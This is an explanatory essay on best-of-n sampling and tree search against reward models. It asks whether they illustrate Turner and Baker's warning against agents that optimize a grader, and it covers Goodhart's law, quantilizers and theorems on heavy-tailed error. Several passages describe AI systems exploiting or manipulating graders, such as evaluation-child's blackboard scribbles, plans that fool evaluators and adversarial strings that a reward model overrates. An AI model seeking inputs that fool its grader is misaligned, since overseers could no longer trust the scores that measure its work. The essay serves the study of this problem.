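# Best-of-n sampling and search against reward models: do they bear out the warning against optimizing a grader?

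## Reward models, verifiers and search at inference time

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model chooses each word, or piece of a word, at random according to probabilities it computes, so it can give different answers to the same question. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n answers, a second program scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Tree search scores partial answers as the model writes them and extends the ones that score well. Both are inference-time methods, meaning that the extra computation happens while the model is answering rather than during training.

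The base model writes the candidates, and the grader, which can be a neural network, an ordinary program or a person, scores them. The grader's number is a proxy score for the true reward, which is what the answer is worth to the people who built the system. A higher proxy score usually means a higher true reward, which is why the grader is useful, but problems arise when it doesn't.

### The graders

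A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, because comparing two answers is far easier than writing the ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers from 21 language models. One participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer.

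To learn from such a choice, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the network gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.1 and the Zuma answer 0.6. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of about 82% that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the preferences people actually expressed as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 2.1 has no meaning by itself, and adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities.

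The label also doesn't record why the person preferred one answer. They may have chosen the Ramaphosa answer because it was right, because it was longer, or because it ended with polite advice. The network can reduce its training error by learning any feature that tends to correlate with being preferred.

A verifier has the narrower job of estimating whether an answer is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built an early one for grade-school arithmetic. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second network to predict the label. For each new problem, they drew 100 solutions and returned the one the network scored as most likely to be correct. The gain was about what they would have expected from a language model thirty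 times larger. But a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and they labeled such solutions correct too. They also found that verifiers much smaller than the language model still worked well, and suspected that verifiers often relied on rather coarse cues.

That network is an outcome verifier, which judges the solution as a whole. A process reward model scores every step. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses both formats, with models that reply in words. Its outcome model reads a problem and a solution and returns one "Yes" or "No", while its process model returns a verdict on each step and then a final one. The meaning of a step's score depends on the labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that some developers label a step by whether it is logically correct, and others by how likely it is to lead to a correct final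 answer. These labels can differ, since a logically correct step may not help solve the problem. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used the second kind of label, which they estimated by having the base model finish the solution repeatedly from each step.

A process reward model is still a learned network, and its score is a prediction. Some answers can instead be checked by a program. A unit test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the output with what it should be. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every inference follows from the rules of its logic. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a programmatic check as "checked rather than predicted". But code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and a valid proof may establish a different theorem from the one its reader had in mind. No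 such program exists for much of what people want from an answer, such as tact or good advice.

### Choosing among answers

Suppose the prompt is "A teacher buys 5 packs of 12 pens and gives 2 pens to each of 23 pupils. How many pens are left?" The right answer is 60 − 46 = 14. The system draws four candidate answers from the base model, an outcome verifier estimates the probability that each is correct, and the system returns the candidate with the highest estimate.

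| Candidate | What the base model wrote | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three bare lines of arithmetic, answer 14 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 2 | The same working in full sentences, answer 14 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | Numbered steps, units throughout and a closing "check", but 23 × 2 = 44, answer 16 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 4 | Counts the pens bought and stops, answer 60 | 0.09 | 0 |

The user gets candidate 3, which is wrong. Picking at random would have given a right answer half the time. If the system had stopped after two draws, it would have returned candidate 2, which is right, so the larger n led to the error here. An exploit is an answer whose proxy score is far above its worth because of a flaw in the grader. Candidate 3 is an exploit if, for example, it got its score because the verifier treats tidy layout as correctness. One bad pick is not enough to show what researchers call overoptimization,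 in which selecting harder on the proxy score lowers the true reward on average over many prompts.

Other selection rules would have done better on these four candidates. A majority vote over final answers gives 14. So does the weighted version of best-of-n that Snell and colleagues used, which adds up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer. The total is 0.62 + 0.71 = 1.33 for 14 and 0.88 for 16. A process reward model might have caught the error in the line 23 × 2 = 44. A program that compares the final answer with 14 would have rejected candidate 3, but somebody has to know the correct answer beforehand, which is possible on a benchmark but rarely for a user with a real question.

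Beam search applies the grader after each step of a solution, so the grader can influence an answer dozens of times instead of once. In the version Snell and colleagues used, with a budget of 16 and a width of 4, the base model writes 16 possible first steps and a process reward model scores them. The system keeps the best four and discards the rest. The base model then writes four possible next steps for each survivor, which makes 16 partial solutions to score again. This repeats until the solutions end or the search has run 40 rounds. The system then chooses among the finished solutions as in best-of-n.

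Monte Carlo tree search can return to a branch it had left. It keeps a tree of partial answers and records how often it has visited each one and the average score of the answers below it. Each round starts at the root and moves down the tree, favoring branches with a high average but adding a bonus for those it has seldom visited. At the edge of the tree, the base model adds a new step, and the system estimates that step's value by either completing the solution or using a learned network. It then updates the averages of every branch on the path. The bonus keeps the search from settling too early on a branch whose first score was high by chance. Snell and colleagues tested a simpler relative called lookahead search, a form of beam search in which the base model writes a few steps ahead before the grader scores the current one. It has no bonus and no randomness in those extra steps.

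### Selecting is not training

Developers can also use the same scores to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the base model answers many prompts, the grader scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After thousands of adjustments, the model may write answers that the base model would almost never have written.

Best-of-n does not change the model's weights. The base model writes every answer in the ordinary way, and a high score on one prompt has no effect on what it writes for the next. The system must therefore draw and score n answers for every question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes best-of-n as a search very close to the original model. Its answers move away from the base model's, as measured by the usual KL divergence, only about as fast as the logarithm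 of n, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended. Beam search can move further from the base model than best-of-n. The base model still writes every step, but the scores determine which partial solutions it continues, so the finished solution may be one that plain sampling would very rarely produce.

In practice, selection is not always separate from training. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that many developers use a reward model to select answers and then fine-tune the language model on them.

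### Why the winner disappoints

When an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, the chosen option's real value will on average fall short of its estimate, even if no estimate was biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this for decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It happens because every estimate contains some error, and the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose error was favourable.

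If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With a hundred options it averages about 2.5, although the chosen option is still worth zero. The gap between the chosen option's estimated and true values narrows when the options' true values lie further apart. This pattern remained after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulated figures in their paper.

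This curse is milder than overoptimization, though the two are easily confused. When errors follow the same bell curve for every option, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, but its expected value is lower than the estimate. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy moves each estimate toward the value expected before the analysis. In this simple case, that corrects the forecast without changing the choice. Harder selection can make the outcome worse only if the grader's errors follow a different pattern.

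Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to guide decisions. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which a proxy can diverge from a goal when people use it this way.

Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one.

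In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the earlier relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better. It keeps giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the world breaks the link between a proxy and the goal. For example, a planner might put windmills where a model predicts strong wind, but build so many that they slow the wind.

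Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Best-of-n only selects among finished texts, which is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Adversarial effects would require the base model to write answers intended to get past the grader. In 2022, Gao and colleagues judged the GPT-3-family models in their experiments too weak to do this. That judgement is less reassuring for newer models, and for base models that earlier training has already pushed toward whatever a similar grader scores highly.

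In the same year, the AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker warned that an AI built to find plans which a grader rates highly will find plans that fool the grader. Candidate 3 in the table seems to be a small example of this, though nothing in that system was looking for a way to fool the verifier. The base model wrote four solutions without access to the scores, one of them happened to be wrong but tidy, and a line of code selected the solution with the highest score. Does this kind of selection show what happens when a system chooses a plan for its grade?

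## The warning against optimizing a grader, and whether best-of-n is a case of it

Many proposals for building safe AI divide the system into an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which estimates how good each plan is. In *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs*, Turner and Baker (2022) argue that this is a mistake if the actor's goal is to get high grades. Their running example is an AI meant to make an enormous number of diamonds. The developers build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will yield, and train an actor to find the plans the grader rates highest.

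Suppose the training works perfectly, so that the actor looks for plans with high ratings. A plan that yields many diamonds gets a high rating, but so does a plan that yields none and makes the grader badly overestimate it. Nothing in the actor favors the plan that yields diamonds. Researchers call the misleading plan an adversarial input, meaning an input that an attacker or a search selects because it makes a system err. If such a plan is easier to find than a good one, or gets a higher rating, the actor will choose it. Better training of the actor would not help, because the actor already does what its developers trained it to do.

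### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner and Baker explain the difference with a parable. A mother wants her son to work hard at school. She can make him care about working hard, which gives her "value-child". Or she can make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard, which gives her "evaluation-child". Each day, evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to score his plans, then follows the plan with the highest score.

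At first the two boys behave alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. He works a little less and spends more time there. When he is much smarter, he works out her whole evaluation procedure and finds that the model returns 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees. By then his plans have nothing to do with school. Value-child has no use for the scribbles because he discards any plan in which he expects not to work hard.

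Evaluation-child's grader is a function in his own head, and he searches for inputs that make it return a large number. He never bribes his mother or interferes with her judgement, so the warning is separate from reward tampering, in which an AI alters the machinery that produces its score. This makes the warning relevant to best-of-n, where a candidate answer can get a score it does not deserve even though it cannot change the reward model's weights.

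Value-child makes mistakes too. The commenter tailcalled pointed out that the child might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would cure his distraction, and ask a friend to operate. Turner (2022), in *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans*, concedes that this would be a fatal upward error in evaluation. He claims only that value-child, unlike evaluation-child, does not look for such errors.

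Turner wrote this second essay because he thought many readers had missed the point of the first. In it he imagines a person fanatical about pink diamonds, another fanatical about white ones, and an AI that wants high evaluations of diamond plans. He expects superintelligent versions of both people to make diamonds, and he expects the AI not to. He is reluctant to call the problem a case of Goodhart's law because he thinks "diamonds" and "a high estimate of diamonds" are too different for one to count as a close proxy for the other. If he is right, an experiment in which true reward falls under heavy selection would not be enough to confirm his argument, because Goodhart's law already predicts such a fall.

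Both essays also appeal to the non-adversarial principle, a design rule against building any computation that is trying to hurt its builders, even if they expect to contain it. The usual illustration is a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. In the actor–grader design, the actor uses computation to find the grader's weak points, and the grader uses computation to defend them.

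Turner judged, without a calculation, that developers had about a 95% chance of failing to train a grader that is secure against an actor of its own level, and about a 90% chance of failing even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. Turner and Baker support this judgement by noting that simple goals do not seem to make a grader easier to secure. Even for petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry or playing tic-tac-toe, they expect a superintelligent actor with a large space of real-world plans to find a way around the grader. If the difficulty came from the complexity of human values, a strawberry grader ought to be much easier to secure, so they blame the actor-grader design.

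The essays draw on shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope. According to the theory, a mind's values are many small influences on its decisions, called shards. Past rewards build up these shards, and particular situations activate them.

Turner (2022), in *Alignment Allows "Nonrobust" Decision-Influences and Doesn't Require Robust Grading*, concludes from this that values steer a search rather than serve as its target. Someone who values candy has thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for candy on sight or planning to get some when hungry. If one of them disappeared, the person would still value candy. But a plan that made the candy-related neurons fire as strongly as possible would probably contain no candy. People also choose what to think about next, and someone who cares about candy can predict that looking for ways to fool himself will not get him any. On this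 account, an agent that values diamonds can do well with an imperfect evaluator because it has no wish to search for the imperfections. Turner describes a way training could produce such an agent, which he finds plausible, but says that it leaves real questions open.

### What the warning covers

Turner argues against two designs that are easy to confuse. One is an agent motivated by the grade, like evaluation-child. The other is argmax over all plans, in which the system considers every possible plan and takes the one with the highest score. Both end up exploiting flaws in the grader. The grade-motivated agent finds them because it understands the grader and looks for them. Argmax needs no understanding or motive, because it scores every plan, including those that mislead the grader.

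Turner and Baker imagine a very careful grader for the argmax design, a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan before scoring it. The number of possible action sequences is exponentially large, and human minds are not secure systems. So they expect some sequence to exist that would impair all the humans, make them stop early and get them to return a huge score. An exhaustive search would select such a sequence even if nobody had thought of it.

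In the essays, Turner does not object to grading an agent during training or to comparing a few plans. If developers reward a robot for touching a diamond, the reward shapes its later behavior, but the robot need not be seeking reward. A person who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not optimizing a grader in Turner's sense. He would be if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. A December 2022 clarification defines grader optimization as the case where the grader's output is "the main / only quantity being optimized by the actor".

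The warning also depends on how many actions are available. Turner thinks the problem should be fairly mild when an AI chooses from a small set. He expects it to be serious once an action can be something like a three-paragraph description in English, because a smart agent will find texts that manipulate whoever rates them. If a writer had only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10^200 different texts of 200 words. Language models routinely write longer answers than that, so the space of possible answers in best-of-n is easily large enough to worry him.

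Turner also accepts that some graders are safe to maximize. One reader suggested a rule that gives 1 to chewing bubble gum in one exact way and 0 to everything else. A search against this rule finds the intended plan because the developers wrote the answer into the grader. Turner's revised guess is that nobody knows how to build an argmax agent that acts in the real world, finds a plan its designers could not have specified, and does what they wanted. A search against a proof checker meets part of that description, since the checker can accept a proof that nobody could have written down beforehand and rejects invalid steps however persuasively they are argued. But a proof is not a plan that changes the world, so this search is not a counterexample.

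### Best-of-n and tree search against the definition

The table compares the two designs that Turner attacks with best-of-n from an ordinary base model and with tree search.

| Condition | Agent motivated by the grade | Argmax over all plans | Best-of-n | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the score the only thing selected on? | Yes | Yes | In the final choice, yes; the base model determines what is in the sample | In the choice of branches, largely; the base model determines which steps are available |
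| Does the generator know the grader? | Yes, and better as it gets smarter | It has no need to | No | No, but the scores determine which partial answers it continues |
| Does the generator aim at the grade? | Yes | No, it lists everything | No | No, but the program around it moves toward high scores |
| How large is the set searched? | Whatever the agent can think of | Every plan | n answers, such as the 100 that Cobbe and colleagues drew | Up to 640 steps in the beam search described earlier |
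| Does the output act on the world? | Yes | Yes | Usually a person reads it; sometimes a program runs it | The same |

Best-of-n takes an argmax, but only over a small sample, and no part of the system has a high grade as its goal. If "the actor" in Turner's definition means the base model, then it isn't optimizing the score, because it never receives it. If it means the whole system, then the system does pick the final output by score alone, but nearly all the outputs that could have fooled the verifier are missing from the sample because the base model was unlikely to write them.

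How often best-of-n exploits a given flaw in a verifier depends heavily on the size of the sample. Suppose one in a million of the base model's answers is an exploit good enough to outscore every correct answer. With n = 100, the system will draw such an exploit on about one prompt in 10,000. With n = 1,000,000, it will do so on about 63% of prompts. Argmax over all answers would return an exploit every time. With the same verifier, an agent that knew the exploit and wanted the grade could write it on the first attempt.

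*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats exploitation as a matter of degree, which suits this comparison better than a yes-or-no definition. It discusses a main AI system and a learned helper, such as a model that supplies the main system's training signal. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if it has an incentive to do so or understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely when the optimization has a goal largely independent of the helper's output. It also depends on the main system's ability, including how much computation it can spend on developing an exploit. In best-of-n, the base model has neither the incentive nor the awareness, but the selection step depends entirely on the output of the helper, which is the reward model, and developers can strengthen that selection by raising n.

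The table assumes a base model that has not been trained on similar scores. Such training may make answers that exploit the reward model more common in the sample, but in Turner's view it does not prove that the model seeks reward. Two more rows of the table would change if the model reasoned about how a grader will score it.

In tree search, the base model still does not optimize for the grade, but the search selects on the score more often. The beam search described earlier keeps a quarter of the partial solutions in each round. If a solution has ten steps and, for simplicity, the scores of successive steps are assumed to be independent, plain sampling would land in the top quarter at every step about once in a million attempts. Beam search finds such a solution after scoring 160 steps. The number of candidates therefore understates how strongly this method selects on the score.

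Monte Carlo tree search comes closer still to a search for exploits. Because it favors branches that have scored well, it tends to return to an answer the evaluator overrated and explore others nearby. The grade now affects where the system searches as well as what it keeps, although the program is only following a rule for dividing up computation and has no model of the evaluator to reason about.

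Turner's sketch of a safer agent has some of the same structure. In the pseudocode accompanying the third essay, an agent that values diamonds starts with an empty plan, samples five changes to it from a generative model, accepts a change if its "diamond shard" predicts more diamonds, and then samples again. On its own, this loop could reasonably be called a local search against a learned evaluator. Turner distinguishes it from grader optimization because the agent also evaluates plans about how to plan, and rejects ways of searching that it expects to mislead it. Ordinary best-of-n has no such step. Discussing this code in the comments, Turner said he was still somewhat confused about exactly where the distinction lies, which was why he had mostly explained it through examples.

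Turner's definition of grader optimization excludes best-of-n, since he gives picking the best of a few plans as an example of what he does not mean. But best-of-n is subject to the optimizer's curse, which he uses to explain why grader optimization fails. Raising n moves best-of-n closer to an argmax over all plans, though even at very large n the base model determines which answers are likely to appear.

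### Objections and replies

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, accepted the argument but rejected the advice. In a comment on *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans*, he wrote that any capable AI's plans must come from strong selection, and that strong selection leads to bad outcomes whenever its target is slightly wrong. An agent that wants high evaluations may trick the evaluator, and an agent with instilled values may have values slightly different from the intended ones. Shah's example of the second danger is "almost-value-child", who values difficult work for its own sake, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. He thought Turner had examined the first danger but ignored the second.

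Turner replied that the two designs fail under different conditions. The actor–grader system does not make diamonds even if the actor is perfectly aligned to the grades and the grader truly cares about diamonds, whereas an AI that really values diamonds does make them. He also argued that values do not have to be perfect, since people can love their mothers for a lifetime without some exactly correct form of love.

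Shah was not persuaded. If developers mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward an AI for a plan that produced the pictures, they may instill a value for pictures, which the AI will then pursue with all its ability. *AGI Will Have Learnt Utility Functions* makes the compatible point that an agent with a broken utility function need not act erratically and can pursue a bizarre goal coherently. Shah also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only robust enough that this particular agent can't exploit the errors it would make. This seems right for best-of-n, at least, because the reward model only has to give sensible scores to the n sampled answers, and its scores for the other 10^200 texts don't matter.

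Another commenter argued that people plan by more or less optimizing a grader's output: they think of things to do, get a feeling about each, and do what feels best. The commenter added that no one could build a generally intelligent AI that worked otherwise. Turner replied that a person can use feelings to compare plans without having good feelings as the goal. A commenter then separated two claims. The weaker is that one part of an AI lists plans and another part grades them. The stronger adds that the AI has a representation of its own grader and makes plans in order to get high outputs from it, as a hedonist might. Turner had no objection to an AI that fits only the weaker claim. Best-of-n and tree search are both of this kind.

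Turner also quotes Vivek Hebbar's suggestion for how an agent could have an evaluator and still decline to search against it. The agent asks the evaluator to rate the plan "search very widely and do whatever I rate highest". A good evaluator takes its own blind spots into account and gives this plan a low rating. Turner liked the idea, though he saw no need for Hebbar's further assumption that the agent is loyal to some idealized utility function. A reward model that scores arithmetic solutions cannot judge how widely to search against its own scores, so in best-of-n the developers have to make that judgement when they choose n.

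A commenter on the first essay raised the objection about capability, observing that developers may well generate several plans and pick the best, or use Monte Carlo tree search, because planning against a utility function is a useful technique. Without a safe substitute, advice not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans might mean giving up what makes those systems capable. Turner replied that he did not want to avoid planning as such, and that he objected to design choices that require a grader to withstand every adversarial plan. Wei Dai, another participant, worried that an AI that does not approximate argmax will lose to one that does, if they start with equal resources. Turner thought this was backwards, because argmax wastes effort considering plans designed to fool it and then resisting them, while a sensible agent would not search that part of the space. Measured results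 for best-of-n bear on this dispute, since they show how much capability a small, restricted search can add before its errors outweigh the gain.

The last objection is the most useful for best-of-n. Turner is reassured that realistic agents consider only a few plans. Shah answered that generating only two or three plans is not in itself a safeguard, because those plans are not random and it matters where they came from. If they resemble plans that people have tried before, that would help, but only until someone needs a new kind of plan. If nothing has selected them strongly, the AI is probably not very capable. The source also matters in best-of-n, where the candidates come from the base model. Best-of-n is as mild as it is partly because a model trained on human writing mostly produces the kinds of answers people write, and the grader learned from roughly that kind of answer. With a different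 generator, the same n and grader could be much less safe.

Dai doubted that a limited search is safe even with a well-meaning generator. Dai argued that humans consider few plans and are as close as anything to Turner's picture of agents with values, yet they regularly talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. Turner replied that other people are usually optimizing those ideas to win converts, but he accepted Dai's examples as some evidence that dangerous thoughts are more common than he had supposed. Experiments on best-of-n can measure how common exploits are among ordinary candidates.

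### What each side would expect to see

Turner's essays are about agents far more capable than the systems in these experiments, but his argument suggests that best-of-n from a base model should be fairly benign. True reward should rise with n for some time, and when a bad answer wins, it should be an ordinary flawed answer that the base model occasionally writes, like the tidy wrong solution to the pen problem. Serious failures should appear when the generator understands the grader and aims for a high grade, or when a search can include texts that no base model would write. A better grader should reduce accidental exploits but give much less protection against a generator that is trying to fool it.

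On Shah's view, the outcome depends on how hard the system selects and how large the grader's errors are. It should matter little whether an agent, a line of code or a training algorithm does the selecting. Best-of-n, tree search and reinforcement learning should all lower true reward once they optimize hard enough against the same flawed reward model. A better grader should raise the amount of search needed to cause harm, perhaps beyond what developers can run. Dai's argument gives more reason to worry about small searches, since it implies that even a modest n could turn up serious exploits quite often.

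Both Turner and Shah would expect true reward to rise and then fall when the grader is weak enough, so that curve can't show which of them is right. An experimenter could instead keep the grader and n fixed and compare a generator that has never seen the grader with one that knows its rubric and is trying to score well. Because Shah could reply that the informed generator has added more selection of its own, the experimenter should compare answers equally far from what the base model ordinarily writes, measured for instance by KL divergence. If the informed generator's answers are still worse, then aiming at the grade does harm that the amount of selection doesn't explain.

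## What can be proved about choosing the best of n samples

For every base model and every grader, best-of-n selection moves the answers a known distance from the base model and cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as before. It is harder to determine whether the selected answers are good, and the theorems about this depend on what one assumes about the grader's errors.

### Two limits on selection

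To work out the distance, sort everything the base model might write in reply to a prompt by proxy score. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, so that an answer with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the base model writes. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n, so the density of its rank is n·u^(n−1). Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, build their analysis on this density. It is also the factor by which selection makes an answer of rank u more or less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers:

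KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The second step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. The divergence is 1.4 nats at n = 10, about 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Ties between answers can only make the divergence smaller. The formula does not depend on the quality of the grader, so a grader that gave each answer an arbitrary fixed score would move the distribution as far as an excellent one.

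The other limit is that best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n draws. If the base model writes a given answer with probability ε, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is never more than nε. The same bound holds for a class of answers with total probability ε, such as all those that exploit a particular flaw in the grader, no matter how much the grader overrates them.

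This second limit restricts exploits much more tightly than the KL divergence does. If the base model writes an exploit once in a million answers, best-of-1,000 returns it on at most one prompt in 1,000, at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the base model. A model trained by reinforcement learning could be the same 5.9 nats away and give the exploit on nearly half of all prompts, because KL divergence is an average and counts only the logarithm of the increase in each answer's probability. So two systems at equal KL divergence may differ greatly in how much they have raised the probability of a rare answer. An experiment that compares best-of-n with another method at equal divergence, such as the test proposed at the end of the last section, has to allow for this.

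### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design for AI agents that has the same kind of guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. An agent that maximizes its score might choose a plan that causes one. Taylor's agent, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the things people ordinarily do in that situation. *When to Use Quantilization* (Carey, 2019) defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that returns a random action from the top q proportion of the base distribution, ranked by the explicit score.

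A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of the base distribution. Each action in that tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. Suppose each action also does some amount of harm, zero or more, that the score leaves out. Since no action has become more than ten times as likely, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. Similarly, best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so its expected harm is at most n times that of the base model.

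Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer therefore have the same worst case, but the quantilizer's answers have a higher average rank, 0.995 compared with 0.990. No rule that multiplies any answer's probability by at most 100 can do better than the quantilizer, because it raises the top-scoring answers all the way to that cap and never picks the rest. Best-of-100 takes less computation, since closely imitating the quantilizer takes many more than 100 draws, for instance 10,000 draws followed by a random choice among the best 100.

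Both guarantees are relative to the base distribution. If the base model's answers do almost no hidden harm, a hundred times as much may still be tolerable. But a factor of 100 allows every answer to be seriously harmful if one in fifty already is.

### An example with exploits

Suppose that the true reward of the base model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the proxy score is the true reward plus independent normal noise with the same mean and variance. The proxy score then has variance 2. The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest of 100 proxy scores averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Reward and noise contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so the selected answer's expected true reward is half that, about 1.77. In this mild form of the optimizer's curse, the winning score is on average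 twice the answer's true reward, but both keep rising with n, so more selection is always better.

Now suppose one answer in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every ordinary answer but has a true reward of −10. The base model's average true reward falls only from 0 to −0.01. Someone who read 100 of its answers would have a 90% chance of seeing no exploit.

| n | KL divergence in nats | True reward without exploits | Chance of returning an exploit | True reward with exploits |
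|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.09 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 1.44 | 3% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.29 | 63% | −5.5 |

Expected true reward peaks at about 1.11 near n = 26 and drops below the base model's by about n = 180, while the proxy score keeps rising. True reward falls because the benefit of another draw shrinks quickly (going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds only about half a point of true reward), while the chance of including an exploit grows almost in proportion to n. With an exploit rate of one in a million, true reward would still start to fall, but only after thousands of draws.

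### Why the tail of the error matters

The exploits in this example are an extreme case of a more general condition. In *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) study what happens when the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent error and the score required for selection keeps rising. The outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

When errors are normally distributed, their probability falls extremely fast as they get larger. Fewer than 1% of errors that are at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. If true reward and error are both standard normal and an answer scores 10, a true reward of 5 and an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true reward of 0 and an error of 10. High scores therefore come from answers with both a high true reward and a large positive error.

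A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, while true reward is still normal. An error above 10 now has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and a true reward of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as a true reward of 5 with an error of 5. The answer that scores 10 is almost certainly an ordinary answer whose high score comes from error.

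*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves theorems that make this contrast precise. Let V be the true reward, X the independent error, and t the threshold that V + X must reach. If X is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the expected V of answers that reach t may rise at first but returns to the base model's average as t grows. If X has a tail lighter than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without limit.

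A quantilizer picks a random answer from those that score above a threshold. Best-of-n is a mixture of quantilizers whose thresholds rise with n, so both limits apply to it too.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that, with heavy-tailed scores, a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high expected proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. For any constant c, their construction gives a probability of roughly c/t to answers scoring above t. These answers alone add about c to the expected score, and the divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. The model's true reward need not be higher than the base model's. Best-of-n cannot do this, because it must draw enough samples to find a very rare answer.

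"Catastrophic" in these titles means that the result is no better than it would be without selection. One reader of the 2023 post objected that returning to the starting point is hardly a catastrophe. Thomas and Kwa replied that independent error cannot make the outcome worse than that, and that they chose to study this case although they thought dependent error was more important overall. The exploits in the table make true reward fall far below the starting point because the grader's errors depend on the true value of the answers and are largest for the worst ones.

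Another reader gave an example similar to Turner's. An expert who reads a research proposal can usually judge its quality, but if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's opinion no longer tracks its quality at all. The reader did not expect the resulting error to behave like independent noise.

Dependence between the error and true reward can also limit the gain from selection, even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when true reward lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. A very high score then nearly always comes from a mediocre answer with a large error, because an answer good enough to earn that score without error is much rarer. They give the limiting true reward as 0, but it is 1, because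 selection still favors the best of the mediocre answers. With either limit, the gain stops. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every answer, true reward would rise without limit, so making the grader more accurate on the best answers makes selection worse here.

To test whether real reward models have heavy or light tails, researchers used a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, a small chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 strings of random tokens the evidence was less clear, though still consistent with a light tail. The researchers then searched for strings that Starling overrates, using an optimization method made for attacking language models. The best string scored 2.24, while the chat model's own answers averaged 0.33. The chat model would write that string about once in 10^582 attempts, so best-of-n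 has no realistic chance of finding it.

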